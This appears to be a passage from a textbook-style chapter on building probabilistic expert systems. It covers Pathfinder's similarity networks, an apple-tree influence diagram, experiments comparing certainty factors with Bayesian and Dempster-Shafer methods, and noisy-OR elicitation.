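Testing revealed two problems that Heckerman considered more serious than the independence assumption. One was that Nathwani had assigned probabilities of zero too freely. Simple Bayes multiplies probabilities together, so a single zero rules out a disease whatever evidence follows. In preliminary tests, Pathfinder got over 10 per cent of the cases wrong because an unlikely but possible finding had ruled out the correct disease.

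The other problem was the order of the questions. Nathwani had gone through all the findings for one disease at a time. He turned out to prefer going through all the diseases for one finding at a time, which makes it easier to compare how common the finding is in each. He reassessed the whole table in this order, paying close attention to rare events. Pathfinder III used simple Bayes with the new numbers.

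### Similarity networks

In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to replace simple Bayes with a belief network, but failed because Nathwani could not answer many of the questions. When he was asked whether one finding would change his expectation of another in a patient with a known disease, he sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. This was because each finding helped to distinguish a different group of diseases, and he never confused the groups.

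Heckerman concluded that the expert's knowledge was divided into "small worlds" of similar diseases, and designed the **similarity network** to ask about one such world at a time. The procedure has three steps:

1. The expert draws a graph of the diseases and links those that people are likely to confuse. Every disease must be reachable from every other by some path.
2. For each link, the expert imagines that the patient has one of the two linked diseases, and draws a small belief network of the findings that help to tell them apart.
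3. The program merges the small networks. A finding or an arrow belongs to the full network if it appears in at least one of the small ones.

Heckerman illustrates this with five causes of a severe sore throat. The small network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis has an arrow from "tonsils involved" to "pus on the tonsils", because the chance of seeing pus depends on whether the disease affects one tonsil, both or neither. It also has arrows from fever and abdominal pain to "toxic appearance". The small network for two infections around the tonsils, cellulitis and abscess, has fewer findings and no arrows between them. One of those findings is a change in voice quality, which therefore enters the full network even though it does not help to tell strep throat from viral pharyngitis.

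Pathfinder IV has 63 diseases, which form 1,953 pairs, but 62 links are enough to connect them all. The expert therefore has far fewer pairs to compare, and never has to compare two diseases that nobody would confuse.

Heckerman proved that the merged network is faithful to the expert's statements if the diseases are mutually exclusive and cover all the possibilities, the arrows do not form a directed cycle, no arrow points into the disease variable, and no combination of findings completely rules out a disease. Pathfinder did not meet the last condition because many of its probabilities are zero. Nathwani therefore spent over eight hours checking the full network by eye, which he described as "quite painful".

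A second tool, the **partition**, reduces the number of probabilities the expert has to give. For each finding, the expert groups the diseases in which the finding is equally likely and gives one set of probabilities per group. For a change in the lymph node called progressively transformed germinal centres, five groups cover all 63 diseases. For dead cells in the tissue, Nathwani grouped the diseases by how aggressive they are, because the immune system has time to clear dead cells when a disease advances slowly.

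### What the better model cost and what it gained

Heckerman's records of the work on Pathfinder III and IV are unusually detailed:

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Findings | 112 | 108 |
| Hours to define diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to link similar diseases | none | 3 |
| Hours to build the network | none | 32 |
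| Probabilities the system needs | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to assess probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

The belief network needs 4.5 times as many probabilities as simple Bayes, yet Nathwani gave fewer of them because the rest followed from the partitions. He spent about ten seconds on each number, including the time for making the partitions. Representing dependence therefore added the 35 hours he spent on the structure. The objection that probability requires an unreasonable number of judgments assumes that the expert must state every number separately, which Nathwani did not have to do for Pathfinder IV. But the network still took about 80 hours of a specialist's time, and building it also required a new theory and new software.

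Pathfinder IV usually updated its diagnosis in under a second, but it could take almost 20 minutes to process findings in one large cluster, which covered the types of cell in the node. This delay was partly a programming fault, because the algorithm used the independence between clusters but not the independence within them.

Heckerman tested whether the extra work had improved diagnosis by comparing the two versions on 53 referred cases. A community pathologist entered the findings into both, and Nathwani rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. Pathfinder IV averaged 8.94 out of 10 and Pathfinder III 7.99, with a significance level of 0.007. Pathfinder IV agreed with the best diagnosis in 50 cases and Pathfinder III in 47. The average extra loss fell from 340 micromorts to 16, with a significance level of 0.08.

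Nathwani now valued a micromort at $20, twice as much as in the earlier experiment. At that rate, the improvement is worth about $6,000 to each patient. If the expert and the engineer together cost $400 an hour, 40 extra hours cost $16,000, and the better model pays for itself after three cases. This is one of the few attempts to measure both soundness and convenience in dollars. The estimate could easily change, however, because it depends on one man's valuation and on the few cases in which either version chose the wrong diagnosis.

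Heckerman also examined why Nathwani had rated Pathfinder IV at least 1.5 points higher in 12 cases. Representing dependence had helped in eight of them. In only three of those eight had the pathologist entered findings that depended on one another. In the other five, the network had helped earlier, during elicitation. For example, Nathwani found it easier to judge the colour of large cells once he could say which kind they were, because he no longer had to average over the kinds in his head. Partitions contributed in four cases, either by removing accidental differences between diseases or by making comparisons easier.

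The sounder formalism thus improved advice largely because it led the expert to give better numbers. A simulation with correct inputs cannot show this benefit. This finding also goes against the usual assumption that a sounder formalism must make elicitation harder.

The comparison was not perfectly even. Nathwani had learned more about some findings between the two versions, which accounted for part of the improvement in two cases. But the group had tested and refined Pathfinder III on over 300 imagined cases and Pathfinder IV on only about 70, which favored Pathfinder III.

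A larger caution is that this comparison again treated Nathwani's probabilities as the right answer, based on the findings the community pathologist had entered. In a separate study, Heckerman used the patients' true diseases instead, and the difference between the versions disappeared because non-specialists had missed or misidentified enough findings under the microscope to hide it. A hospital choosing between the two programs might have gained more from teaching its pathologists to recognise the findings than from using the better model.

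Pathfinder also led to a commercial product, Intellipath, which covers several kinds of tissue. Henrion and colleagues report that over 250 systems had been sold worldwide when they wrote, which is wider use than MYCIN ever reached.

### Rules and a belief network for apple trees

Pathfinder's methods shared one list of diseases and findings, and in the 1988 experiment they also shared every number. In practice, choosing a different formalism also means asking different questions and building a different model. Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, studied this by applying two approaches to one task, diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. One system used rules, and the other used an influence diagram, which is a belief network with added nodes for decisions and for the value of the outcomes.

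The expert was a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. Waterlogged soil, a severe winter or the fungus *Phytophthora* can damage roots, and a fungicide can control a moderate infection. The evidence includes the type of rootstock, the weather, visible damage and laboratory tests.

The rule-based system reasons from the evidence to the disorder and then to the treatment. A positive laboratory test supports infection, and a suspected infection leads directly to a recommendation of fungicide. In the influence diagram, the arrows run from cause to effect, so infection points to the test result, but the program can still reason backwards from the result to the infection. The diagram also has a node for other root disorders, which can explain some of the symptoms and so make an infection less likely.

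The two systems differ most in how they handle costs. The influence diagram includes the price of treatment, the value of a healthy tree and the damage expected with and without fungicide. Suppose treating a tree costs $20 and would prevent a $100 loss if the tree is infected. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability of infection is above 0.2. A rule that recommends treatment whenever there is enough evidence of infection also contains a threshold, but nobody has to state the costs that would justify it.

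*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a reissue of a paper on the same project, describes how the team built the network of about 30 variables. They began with the decision and its costs, and left out anything unlikely to affect the choice. Then, for each disorder, they asked what could cause it and what signs it could produce. Drawing the structure took about a day. For each probability, the expert first chose a phrase such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up" and then an approximate number.

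Having to state which variables were independent exposed gaps in the model. The expert had first drawn cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as two effects of the recorded weather. On reflection, he decided that they would be related even if the weather records were known. The model lacked a variable for whether the region had actually suffered cold stress, which nobody could observe directly. Adding that variable made the two effects conditionally independent.

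According to Henrion and colleagues, the influence diagram was somewhat larger than the rule-based system and took somewhat more effort to build and quantify, but it could handle a wider range of cases and questions. Advocates of simpler methods would expect such a difference, though many of them feared a larger one. Because the comparison covered only one small system for one crop, it cannot establish how the difference grows with the size of the problem.

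### Whether to copy the expert or correct him

The team also adjusted the rule-based system until its advice matched the plant pathologist's judgment as closely as possible, but did not do the same with the influence diagram. The expert had written eight typical orchard cases for testing, some easy and some with weak or conflicting evidence. In some of these cases, the influence diagram's estimate of the fungicide's value was well below his, and in one the treatment was barely worthwhile according to the diagram.

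Henrion points out that such a disagreement can arise because the model lacks something the expert knows or because the expert has combined the evidence badly. The team therefore went through the model's calculation step by step with the expert. He concluded that the model was right and that he had been overestimating the value of the fungicide.

The case is persuasive because the model's conclusion followed from probabilities and costs that the expert himself had supplied. He saw that these separate judgments contradicted his overall one, and decided he trusted the separate ones more. But his agreement after a long discussion with an advocate of decision analysis does not prove that the conclusion about the fungicide was right, and no orchard trial tested it.

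Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) measured this kind of inconsistency in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, a reissue of an earlier paper. They asked expert mechanics in what order to test the parts of a faulty motorcycle engine, how likely each part was to have failed, and how long each test took. Testing the parts in increasing order of the ratio of test time to probability of failure minimises the expected time.

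Suppose one part takes 2 minutes to test and is at fault with probability 0.2, while another takes 10 minutes and is at fault with probability 0.5. The ratios of test time to fault probability are 10 and 20. Testing the quicker part first takes 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 minutes on average, while testing the part more likely to be at fault first takes 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 minutes.

Kalagnanam and Henrion found that the calculated order reduced the expected cost by an average of 14 per cent compared with the mechanics' own rules. Henrion and colleagues later gave the figure as about 20 per cent. Because the researchers scored both orders with the mechanics' estimates, the calculated order could not have done worse, and the comparison could show only the size of the difference. The advantage remained even when the estimates contained substantial errors, which makes it more likely to hold in a real workshop.

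These results are evidence against using the expert's overall judgment as the only test of a system, as most evaluations of the period did, including those of Pathfinder. Heckerman wanted a program that avoided its expert's mistakes in reasoning, but the scoring counted every departure from Nathwani's final judgment as an error, even if Pathfinder was right. In the 1988 experiment, Nathwani could revise his probabilities after seeing the three methods' results, and he hardly changed them. However, he saw only the results, whereas the apple team took their expert through the reasoning.

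Correcting the expert is also risky, because the model is often wrong. Pathfinder excluded a disease because Nathwani had carelessly given a probability of zero. He was right to object, and a builder who trusted the calculation over him would have kept the mistake.

A builder can resolve such disputes only if each input has a meaning that the expert can check separately. The plant pathologist could reconsider how likely an infection was or how much a tree was worth. An expert who disliked the advice from MYCIN's combined factor for *Pseudomonas* had no separate judgments to examine and could only adjust the factor until the advice looked right.

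Observation can correct an expert's judgments. Nathwani had stated that small clusters of a certain immune cell never occur in most lymph node diseases, but while evaluating Pathfinder III, he saw them in those diseases. He watched for them in his daily work over the following year, and the probabilities he then gave for Pathfinder IV were better than his old ones.

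## Randomised experiments on which method people use most accurately

The lymph node and apple tree projects each relied on one expert. Finding out which method suits people in general requires many participants, a separate group for each method and a problem with known answers. Two experiments in the late 1980s met these conditions and tested the main practical argument for certainty factors, that people find the numbers easier to supply.

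### Guessing the colour of a block

Mitchell, Harp and Simkin (2013), in *A Knowledge Engineer's Comparison of Three Evidence Aggregation Methods*, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s, trained 54 college students on an artificial subject. On each of 324 trials, a student saw the shape of a block and guessed its colour until the guess was right. The experimenters drew the blocks at random from this set, replacing each one after it was drawn:

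| Colour | Squares | Circles | Triangles | All shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| Red | 48 | 16 | 36 | 100 |
| Gold | 24 | 32 | 36 | 92 |
| All colours | 72 | 144 | 108 | 324 |

Two thirds of the circles are green, so a circle is a good clue. A triangle is no help in choosing between the colours.

Eighteen students learned to express their knowledge in the terms of each method. Mitchell and colleagues do not say whether they assigned students at random, but the three groups saw the same sequences of blocks. The students first practised on familiar subjects, such as how economic class relates to party affiliation. After every 81 trials with the blocks, they answered questions like these for each shape and colour:

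- **Bayes:** What fraction of all blocks are red? What fraction of red blocks are square?
- **Certainty factors:** On a scale from −1 to 1, how much does learning that a block is square change your belief that it is red?
- **Dempster-Shafer:** What are the lower and upper limits on the fraction of square blocks that are red?

The experimenters then built a small expert system from each student's answers. By the last 81 trials, students needed about 1.5 guesses per circle, close to the best possible average of 1.44. The groups did not differ significantly in guessing, so any difference between their systems came from how well the students had turned their knowledge into numbers.

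One test gave each system a shape and asked which of two colours was more likely.

| Method | Correct after 81 trials | Correct after 324 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty factors | 85% | 93% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 75% | 95% |
| Bayes | 70% | 85% |

The differences were significant at both stages, and the Bayesian systems were also slightly worse at guessing the colours of single blocks. Only six of these questions have a right answer, three for squares and three for circles, because the colours are equally common among triangles. The Bayesian systems' final deficit was therefore about half a question per system.

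The ranking changed when the systems had to combine evidence. In this test, all the blocks in a bag were the same colour, and each system had to identify that colour from the shapes of 2 to 80 blocks. The Bayesian systems improved fastest as the sample grew, while the MYCIN systems stopped improving at about five blocks. The differences were small, and the Bayesian lead over MYCIN only became statistically significant at 40 blocks, before any other difference did. The Dempster-Shafer systems did well with both small and large samples.

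### What the questions did to the comparison

The Bayes group judged shape given colour, while the other two groups judged colour given shape. Every training trial had shown a shape and asked for a colour, so only the Bayes group had to judge in a direction it had never practised.

To rank two colours, a Bayesian system also needs four judgments, while a system with certainty factors compares only two numbers. To decide whether a square is more likely to be red or gold, the Bayesian system compares 0.31 × 0.48 = 0.15 for red with 0.28 × 0.26 = 0.07 for gold. A large enough error in any of the four judgments reverses the order.

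With many blocks, the Bayes group had the advantage, because a program that combines findings needs the probability of each shape for each colour. Mitchell and colleagues could not explain why the MYCIN systems stopped improving. One possible reason is that students gave a final degree of belief when asked for a change in belief, as MYCIN's own experts apparently did. If a student used the table's true fractions as certainty factors, such as 0.67 for red given a square, MYCIN's formula would rank gold last for a typical sample of any size from a gold bag.

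The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people find probabilities hard to judge. The Dempster-Shafer group, which ranked the colours best after full training, also answered questions about fractions. A fairer comparison would have included a fourth group that gave a single probability for each colour given each shape. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that they tried only one way of obtaining the numbers for each method. They thought it notable that the differences were small, since MYCIN's builders had concluded that experts could not supply Bayesian numbers accurately.

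### Building a system to diagnose a machine

Vaughan and colleagues objected that these students only estimated numbers and never saw what a system did with them. In their own experiment, 60 volunteers from McDonnell Douglas each built a working system and could correct it. Some were experienced knowledge engineers, while others managed artificial intelligence projects or were new to the subject.

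Each volunteer first learned to tell from temperature and pressure readings whether a fictitious machine was malfunctioning. The computer gave the correct answer after every case, and training continued until the volunteer got about 85 per cent right over 20 cases in a row. The cases occurred with these probabilities:

| Temperature | Pressure | Working | Malfunctioning | Chance of malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
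| Normal | Normal | 0.315 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| Normal | High | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.2 |
| High | Normal | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.2 |
| High | High | 0.035 | 0.315 | 0.9 |

The best strategy is to report a malfunction only when both readings are high, which is right 87 per cent of the time. The volunteers also had to learn what counted as high, because the screen showed plain numbers that varied from case to case. For example, normal temperatures averaged 180 and high ones 200.

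Vaughan and colleagues then randomly assigned ten volunteers to each of six methods:

- **EMYCIN** takes one certainty factor per rule.
- **PROSPECTOR** takes two strengths per rule, along with prior odds for the evidence and the conclusion.
- **The independence model** is the four-combination model from the tuning study. It takes the proportion of malfunctions for each of the four combinations of readings.
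- **The linear equation** takes three proportions.
- **The fuzzy set method** takes eight numbers for each type of reading, to define when it counts as high, and a strength for each rule.
- **The Dempster-Shafer version** takes the readings at which belief in "working" or "malfunctioning" should reach certain levels.

The volunteers tested their systems on readings they chose and edited the systems until they were satisfied. Each system then diagnosed 30 new cases. The table separates consistent evidence, where both readings were normal or both high, from mixed evidence, where only one was high. It also gives the average strength volunteers assigned to each kind of mixed evidence, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

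| Method | Correct on consistent evidence | Correct on mixed evidence | Strength when only pressure is high | Strength when only temperature is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Linear equation | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fuzzy set method | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
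| Dempster-Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A system that always answered "working" when the evidence was mixed would be right about 80 per cent of the time. The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were right less than half the time, so they must have reported a malfunction in roughly eight or nine of every ten mixed cases.

With only ten people per method, the overall differences in accuracy were not significant. The methods did differ significantly in how their accuracy varied from case to case. In a follow-up test, EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR were less accurate on mixed evidence than any method was on consistent evidence.

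### How the rule strengths became too high

Of the explanations Vaughan and colleagues considered for the failure on mixed evidence, only inaccurate rule strengths fitted the data. The true chance of a malfunction with mixed evidence is 0.2. Every group's numbers were above that, but those for EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR were much further above it. These two groups had not misunderstood the machine, because during training they had guessed "malfunction" in mixed cases no more often than the other groups. Forgetting to write rules for mixed cases did not explain the failure either, because systems with explicit rules for them were generally less accurate than those that relied on default values.

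The probabilities in the machine problem may explain how someone who understood the machine could choose such numbers. When the temperature is high, the machine is malfunctioning 69 per cent of the time, because the pressure is usually high as well. It is therefore reasonable to treat a high temperature as fairly strong evidence of a malfunction. But the rule "if the temperature is high, then the machine is malfunctioning" also applies when the pressure is normal and the chance of a malfunction is only 20 per cent. EMYCIN counts normal pressure against a malfunction only if the builder writes another rule for it. Rules that each look right can together give wrong advice, as in Clancey's umbrella example.

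The formulas could have handled the problem. With the correct ratios, PROSPECTOR multiplies the odds of a malfunction by 3.2 for each high reading and by 0.215 for each normal one. If the overall chance of a malfunction is 0.41, this gives a probability of 0.03 when both readings are normal, 0.32 when one is high and 0.88 when both are, all of which lead to the right diagnosis. At least one volunteer built a very accurate system with each method, so the poor averages show how hard the methods were to use.

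Vaughan and colleagues concluded that users of EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR found it hard to see how the numbers in different rules affected one another. The independence model avoids this difficulty because each of its numbers describes one combination of readings. A builder can correct the number for "only the temperature is high" without changing the answer for any other combination.

The volunteers' ratings of how comprehensive, consistent and easy to use the methods were did not reveal the problem. The ratings did not differ significantly between methods, but each person had used only one and could not compare it with the others. Users of the linear equation needed an average of 8.1 trials to tune it, while PROSPECTOR's users, who set an average of 13 numbers, needed more than twice as many trials.

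This difference disappeared when Vaughan and colleagues adjusted for the number of parameters, which suggests that each parameter takes about the same effort to tune whatever the method. PROSPECTOR still takes more effort overall than the linear equation because it has more parameters to set.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Certainty factors came near the top in the ranking test with blocks but near the bottom on mixed evidence about the machine. The ranking test used one finding at a time, whereas a mixed case requires a system to combine two findings that are weak evidence separately but strong evidence together. The MYCIN systems also fell behind when Mitchell and colleagues had their systems combine many findings. In both experiments, people could say how one finding bears on a conclusion, but their certainty factors worked less well when combined.

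The two probability groups also had different tasks. Mitchell's Bayes group had to judge how likely the evidence was given the conclusion. The independence group judged how often the machine malfunctioned given its readings, which is what they had learned in training. Their systems did best on mixed evidence. The form of the question probably affects accuracy at least as much as whether the method belongs to probability theory.

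The builders in the second experiment made the errors even though they had feedback, which should have given them an advantage. They chose their own test readings and compared the system's answers with their own opinions, so someone who tried mainly typical readings could be satisfied with a system that failed on mixed ones.

Neither experiment can settle which method a real system should use. The participants were novices who had learned a tiny subject from examples, and both teams doubted that such knowledge resembles what a specialist gains from years of practice. Vaughan and colleagues add that people may only be able to state simple relations in a complex subject, so the disadvantage of rules might disappear. In such a subject, the independence model would also lose its convenience, because it needs a number for every combination of readings.

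### Later experiments

Two later studies by the same researcher gave opposite results. Schocken (1991), in *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Belief Languages*, asked 12 doctoral students and three professors to rank ten fictitious candidates for an academic post by their chances of tenure. Each participant built a set of rules and assigned it probabilities in one session and certainty factors in another, two months apart. Schocken varied the order of the two methods.

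The Bayesian system came closer than the certainty factor system to the professors' pooled ranking for 11 of the 15 participants (p = 0.059). The two systems did not differ significantly in how well they matched each participant's own ranking. The sample was small, and the professors who set the standard were also participants. Schocken's conclusion that the Bayesian method was the only reasonable choice was therefore too strong.

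Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, then used a task with known answers. Over six weeks, business students studied 66 fictitious companies that had repaid or defaulted on a loan. Three conditionally independent yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a company was private, helped predict the outcome. Schocken and Wang dropped seven of the 35 students because their own predictions contradicted the true ranking. The other 28 gave numbers for both methods, in random order.

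The two systems ranked eight types of company identically for ten students. Across the whole group, the rankings from certainty factors were closer than the other system's to both the true ranking and the students' own rankings. One of these differences was significant at the 0.05 level and the other only at the 0.10 level.

The Bayesian questions again asked about the evidence given the outcome. The certainty factor questions asked how strongly the student believed, for example, that a private company would repay, on a scale from 50 in the middle to 100 at either end. That is very close to asking for a probability, so this result also favours a type of question as much as a formula. The direction of the questions was the same in both studies, so it can't explain why their results differ.

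Schocken and Wang suggest that certainty factors did better because they need half as many numbers to assess each company, which leaves less room for error. They also show that Bayes' theorem can work from the probability of the outcome given each attribute, which also halves the numbers needed. The experiment with blocks does not fit this explanation well, because its Dempster-Shafer group produced the best final rankings despite having to give 18 numbers, compared with 12 for Bayes and nine for certainty factors.

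In *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities*, Fukukawa and Mock randomly assigned 48 auditors in Japan, with almost ten years' experience on average, to use either belief functions or probabilities in a fictitious audit. The two groups' assessments of risk and of the strength of the evidence did not differ significantly. On one of three items, 80 per cent of the belief function group recognised supporting evidence as supporting, compared with 50 per cent of the probability group. With a significance level of 0.08 on one of several comparisons, this is weak evidence of a difference.

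Both groups made the same large error when they combined their judgments. The accounts were correct only if three statements were all true. Multiplying the auditors' own probabilities for the three statements gave an average of 0.26 in the belief function group and 0.27 in the probability group, but their direct answers about the accounts as a whole averaged 0.67 and 0.65. Using belief functions instead of probabilities did not remove the error, but a program that does the multiplication would.

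With belief networks, the program does that work. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) examined whether lay people can build these networks. They compared 29 people who had a network-building tool with 30 who had general advice on probability and a blank document. On the explicit questions in three complex problems, the tool group earned 48 per cent of the marks and the other group 20 per cent. The study did not compare belief networks with another formalism. The tool group also had 3.5 hours of training instead of 1.5, and people were assigned to groups by the dates they signed up for. Still, people with no special background used a sound method with some success after half a day's training.

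Other studies tested whether certainty factors are intuitive by checking if people combine them as the formulas do. *A Comparison of the Manipulation of Certainty Factors* (Kopcso, Pipino and Rybolt, 1988) found significant differences between people and seven commercial shells, and among the shells. *Certainty Factor Algebras* (Holsapple and Wu, 1994) examined rules with several premises. The share of people whose answers agreed with the usual formulas ranged from about a quarter to nine tenths, depending on the situation. A builder therefore can't assume that a program combines an expert's certainty factors the way the expert expects.

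The newest test concerns ranking theory, in which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn grades disbelief as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to infinity. Disbelief in "A or B" equals the smaller of the disbeliefs in A and in B, just as MYCIN and fuzzy methods take the larger of the two beliefs. In one experiment in *What I Disbelieve* (Go and Anderson, 2026), only 31 per cent of answers followed this rule. People more often chose a value between the two disbeliefs.

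In another of their experiments, 201 students learned how often a computer opponent hid in each of three rooms, then described this in both ranks and probabilities. When the rooms were equally likely, 56 per cent of students gave ranks that matched the true hiding distribution, and 31 per cent gave matching probabilities. This comparison favours ranks partly because any three equal ranks count as a match, while the probabilities must all be close to one third. Across all the opponents, probabilities followed the true frequencies more closely, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.77 for ranks.

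## Field studies of eliciting probabilities from experts

An expert who helps build a real belief network may have to supply thousands of numbers, some of them about combinations of circumstances that nobody has seen, whereas participants in the randomised experiments each supplied a few about a small artificial subject. Reports from real projects show which parts of the work take the most effort, which shortcuts reduce it and how accurate the numbers must be.

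### How fast the tables grow

The tables of a belief network, which double with each yes-or-no cause, grow even faster when the variables have more than two levels. If a variable's direct causes have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ levels and the variable itself has s levels, its table needs

s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

numbers, because the last probability in each distribution follows from the others. A yes-or-no variable with four causes of three levels each needs 81 numbers, and a fifth cause of the same kind raises this to 243.

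Das's *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and the managers' expertise. With five levels for every variable, the expert has to judge 125 distributions, or 500 numbers. The expert gets bored and tired, so distributions given far apart are seldom consistent. Experts also judge a company's prospects by recalling or imagining similar companies, and few people can picture one with very high morale, barely trained staff and incompetent managers.

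Das therefore asks only about combinations that the expert finds natural. For each level of each cause, the expert says which levels of the other causes usually accompany it and gives a distribution for that combination. This takes 15 distributions instead of 125. The expert also gives each cause a weight, and the program fills in the rest of the table with weighted averages of these distributions. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for expertise, 0.3 for training and 0.2 for morale. If the probability of high efficiency is 0.6 in a typical company with high expertise, 0.3 in one with average training and 0.1 in one with low morale, then the probability for a company with all three features is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41.

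An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so this method cannot represent a combination that is worse than every one of its parts. Das acknowledges that builders rarely have another source to check the completed table against, and defends the method by arguing that it follows the way experts judge.

### From cause to effect, or from effect to cause

In *A Backwards View for Assessment* (2013, a reissue of a 1980s paper), Shachter and Heckerman write that expert knowledge is typically stored as rules from evidence to hypothesis, like MYCIN's. In a companion article, *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition*, they argue that experts usually find it simpler to reason from hypothesis to evidence, because causes work in that direction. They recommend building the knowledge base in that direction and letting the computer reverse it. Nathwani's experience with Pathfinder fits this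 advice, since he trusted his probabilities of findings given diseases much more than his evoking strengths.

Probabilities of effects given their causes are also easier to reuse. Suppose a test is positive in 90 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it. A patient who tests positive has a 0.5 probability of having the disease in a clinic where one patient in ten has it, but only 0.08 in a clinic where one in a hundred does. A rule that infers the disease from the test needs a new number in the second clinic, whereas a belief network needs only a new prior probability for the disease.

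The direction of the arrows affects the size of the tables too. If ten yes-or-no symptoms are conditionally independent given a disease, a network with arrows from the disease to the symptoms needs 21 numbers. With the arrows reversed, the disease's table alone would need 1,024 numbers, and the network would also need arrows between the symptoms.

People may find a judgment easy and still get it wrong. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one of medical professionals reasoning about mental illness and two of undergraduates. In all three, people tended to forget about other possible causes when they predicted an effect, but took them into account when they diagnosed a cause.

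This finding matters for how a knowledge engineer words the questions. Suppose influenza by itself produces a cough with probability 0.6, and other causes independently make half of all people cough. The probability of a cough given influenza is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but someone who forgets the other causes will say 0.6. The engineer can reduce this error by asking how likely influenza would be to produce a cough if the other causes were absent, and letting the program account for them, as in noisy-OR.

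Builders of medical networks now mostly work from cause to effect. Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues (2020), in *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development*, offer reusable patterns for doing this. In one, an arrow runs from a patient's actual condition to a test result, and the probability table for the result holds the test's error rates, which a builder can often look up. For an X-ray that detects internal bleeding in the chest, these might be 1 per cent false positives and 5 per cent false negatives. Another pattern inserts an intermediate variable that combines several causes, so that no single table has too many causes. Kyrimi and colleagues add that it helps to show experts a familiar clinical pattern, because they do not think in terms of conditional independence.

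### Noisy-OR in the apple network

The network for apple tree roots shows how much work noisy-OR can save. No model lists every possible cause, so Henrion uses a version with a base rate. Let p₀ be the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present, and pᵢ its probability when cause i is the only one present. The effect fails to appear in the second case only if the unlisted causes and cause i all fail to produce it. If these failures are independent,

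1 − pᵢ = (1 − p₀) × qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that cause i itself fails. Dividing by 1 − p₀ gives qᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀). When several causes are present, the program multiplies all their failure probabilities:

p(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀) over the causes present

The division prevents the formula from counting the base rate again with every cause.

An apple tree that grows late in the season suffers more from cold. A warm autumn, late pruning and late fertilising all encourage late growth. The plant pathologist originally judged all eight combinations of these. Noisy-OR needs only the four numbers in the upper half of this table and calculates the other four from them.

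| Causes present | Probability of late growth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Expert |
| Warm autumn | 0.60 | Expert |
| Late pruning | 0.80 | Expert |
| Late fertilising | 0.80 | Expert |
| Warm autumn and late pruning | 0.91 | Formula |
| Warm autumn and late fertilising | 0.91 | Formula |
| Late pruning and late fertilising | 0.96 | Formula |
| All three | 0.98 | Formula |

For a warm autumn with late pruning, the calculated probability is 1 − 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.91, and the expert had estimated 0.9. Henrion calls the calculated table almost identical to the original for most purposes.

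Noisy-OR reduces the number of estimates an expert must give, and the reduction is larger when disorders have more levels. For example, three disorders can reduce a tree's fine root hairs. One is either present or absent and the other two have three levels each, which makes 18 combinations. Noisy-OR needs five numbers, one for each level of each disorder other than "none". Its results differed from the expert's direct judgments by at most 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

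Visible tissue damage has the same three causes but four levels: none, low, moderate and severe. The full table needs 18 × 3 = 54 numbers, but an extended noisy-OR model needed only 10. The model assumes that the damage equals the worst that any one disorder produces. If one disorder has a 0.7 probability of leaving the damage no worse than moderate, and another has a 0.9 probability, the probability with both is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The results were again very close to the direct judgments.

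The team also combined water stress and winter stress, which had the same effects on the tree, into one variable whose level is the higher of the two. This reduced each of the four tables that depended on them to a third of its size.

These comparisons are encouraging, but all the numbers came from one expert on one subject. Noisy-OR also cannot represent causes that are harmless separately but harmful together. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) consider noisy-OR's assumption that causes act independently too strong for most complex systems. They divide the causes into groups, allow those within a group to interact, and assume independence only between groups.

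For example, the expert may say that honey bees forage less if either rainfall or wind speed is high. These two causes then form one group, joined by "or". In another group, the expert may join the causes by "and" because all of them must be present. With six yes-or-no causes in three groups, the expert describes each group in words and gives it one probability. This version of noisy-OR needs three probabilities, compared with six for the ordinary version and 64 for the full table.

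The expert must then accept that every combination that triggers a group is equally bad, so a storm with heavy rain affects the bees no more than strong wind alone. The builder can avoid this assumption by adding probabilities within the groups. But Drury and colleagues warn that a group often doesn't correspond to anything in the real world, which makes questions about its probability hard to understand. They advise starting with the simple logical version and adding probabilities only if the expert objects.

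### A thousand probabilities for oesophageal cancer

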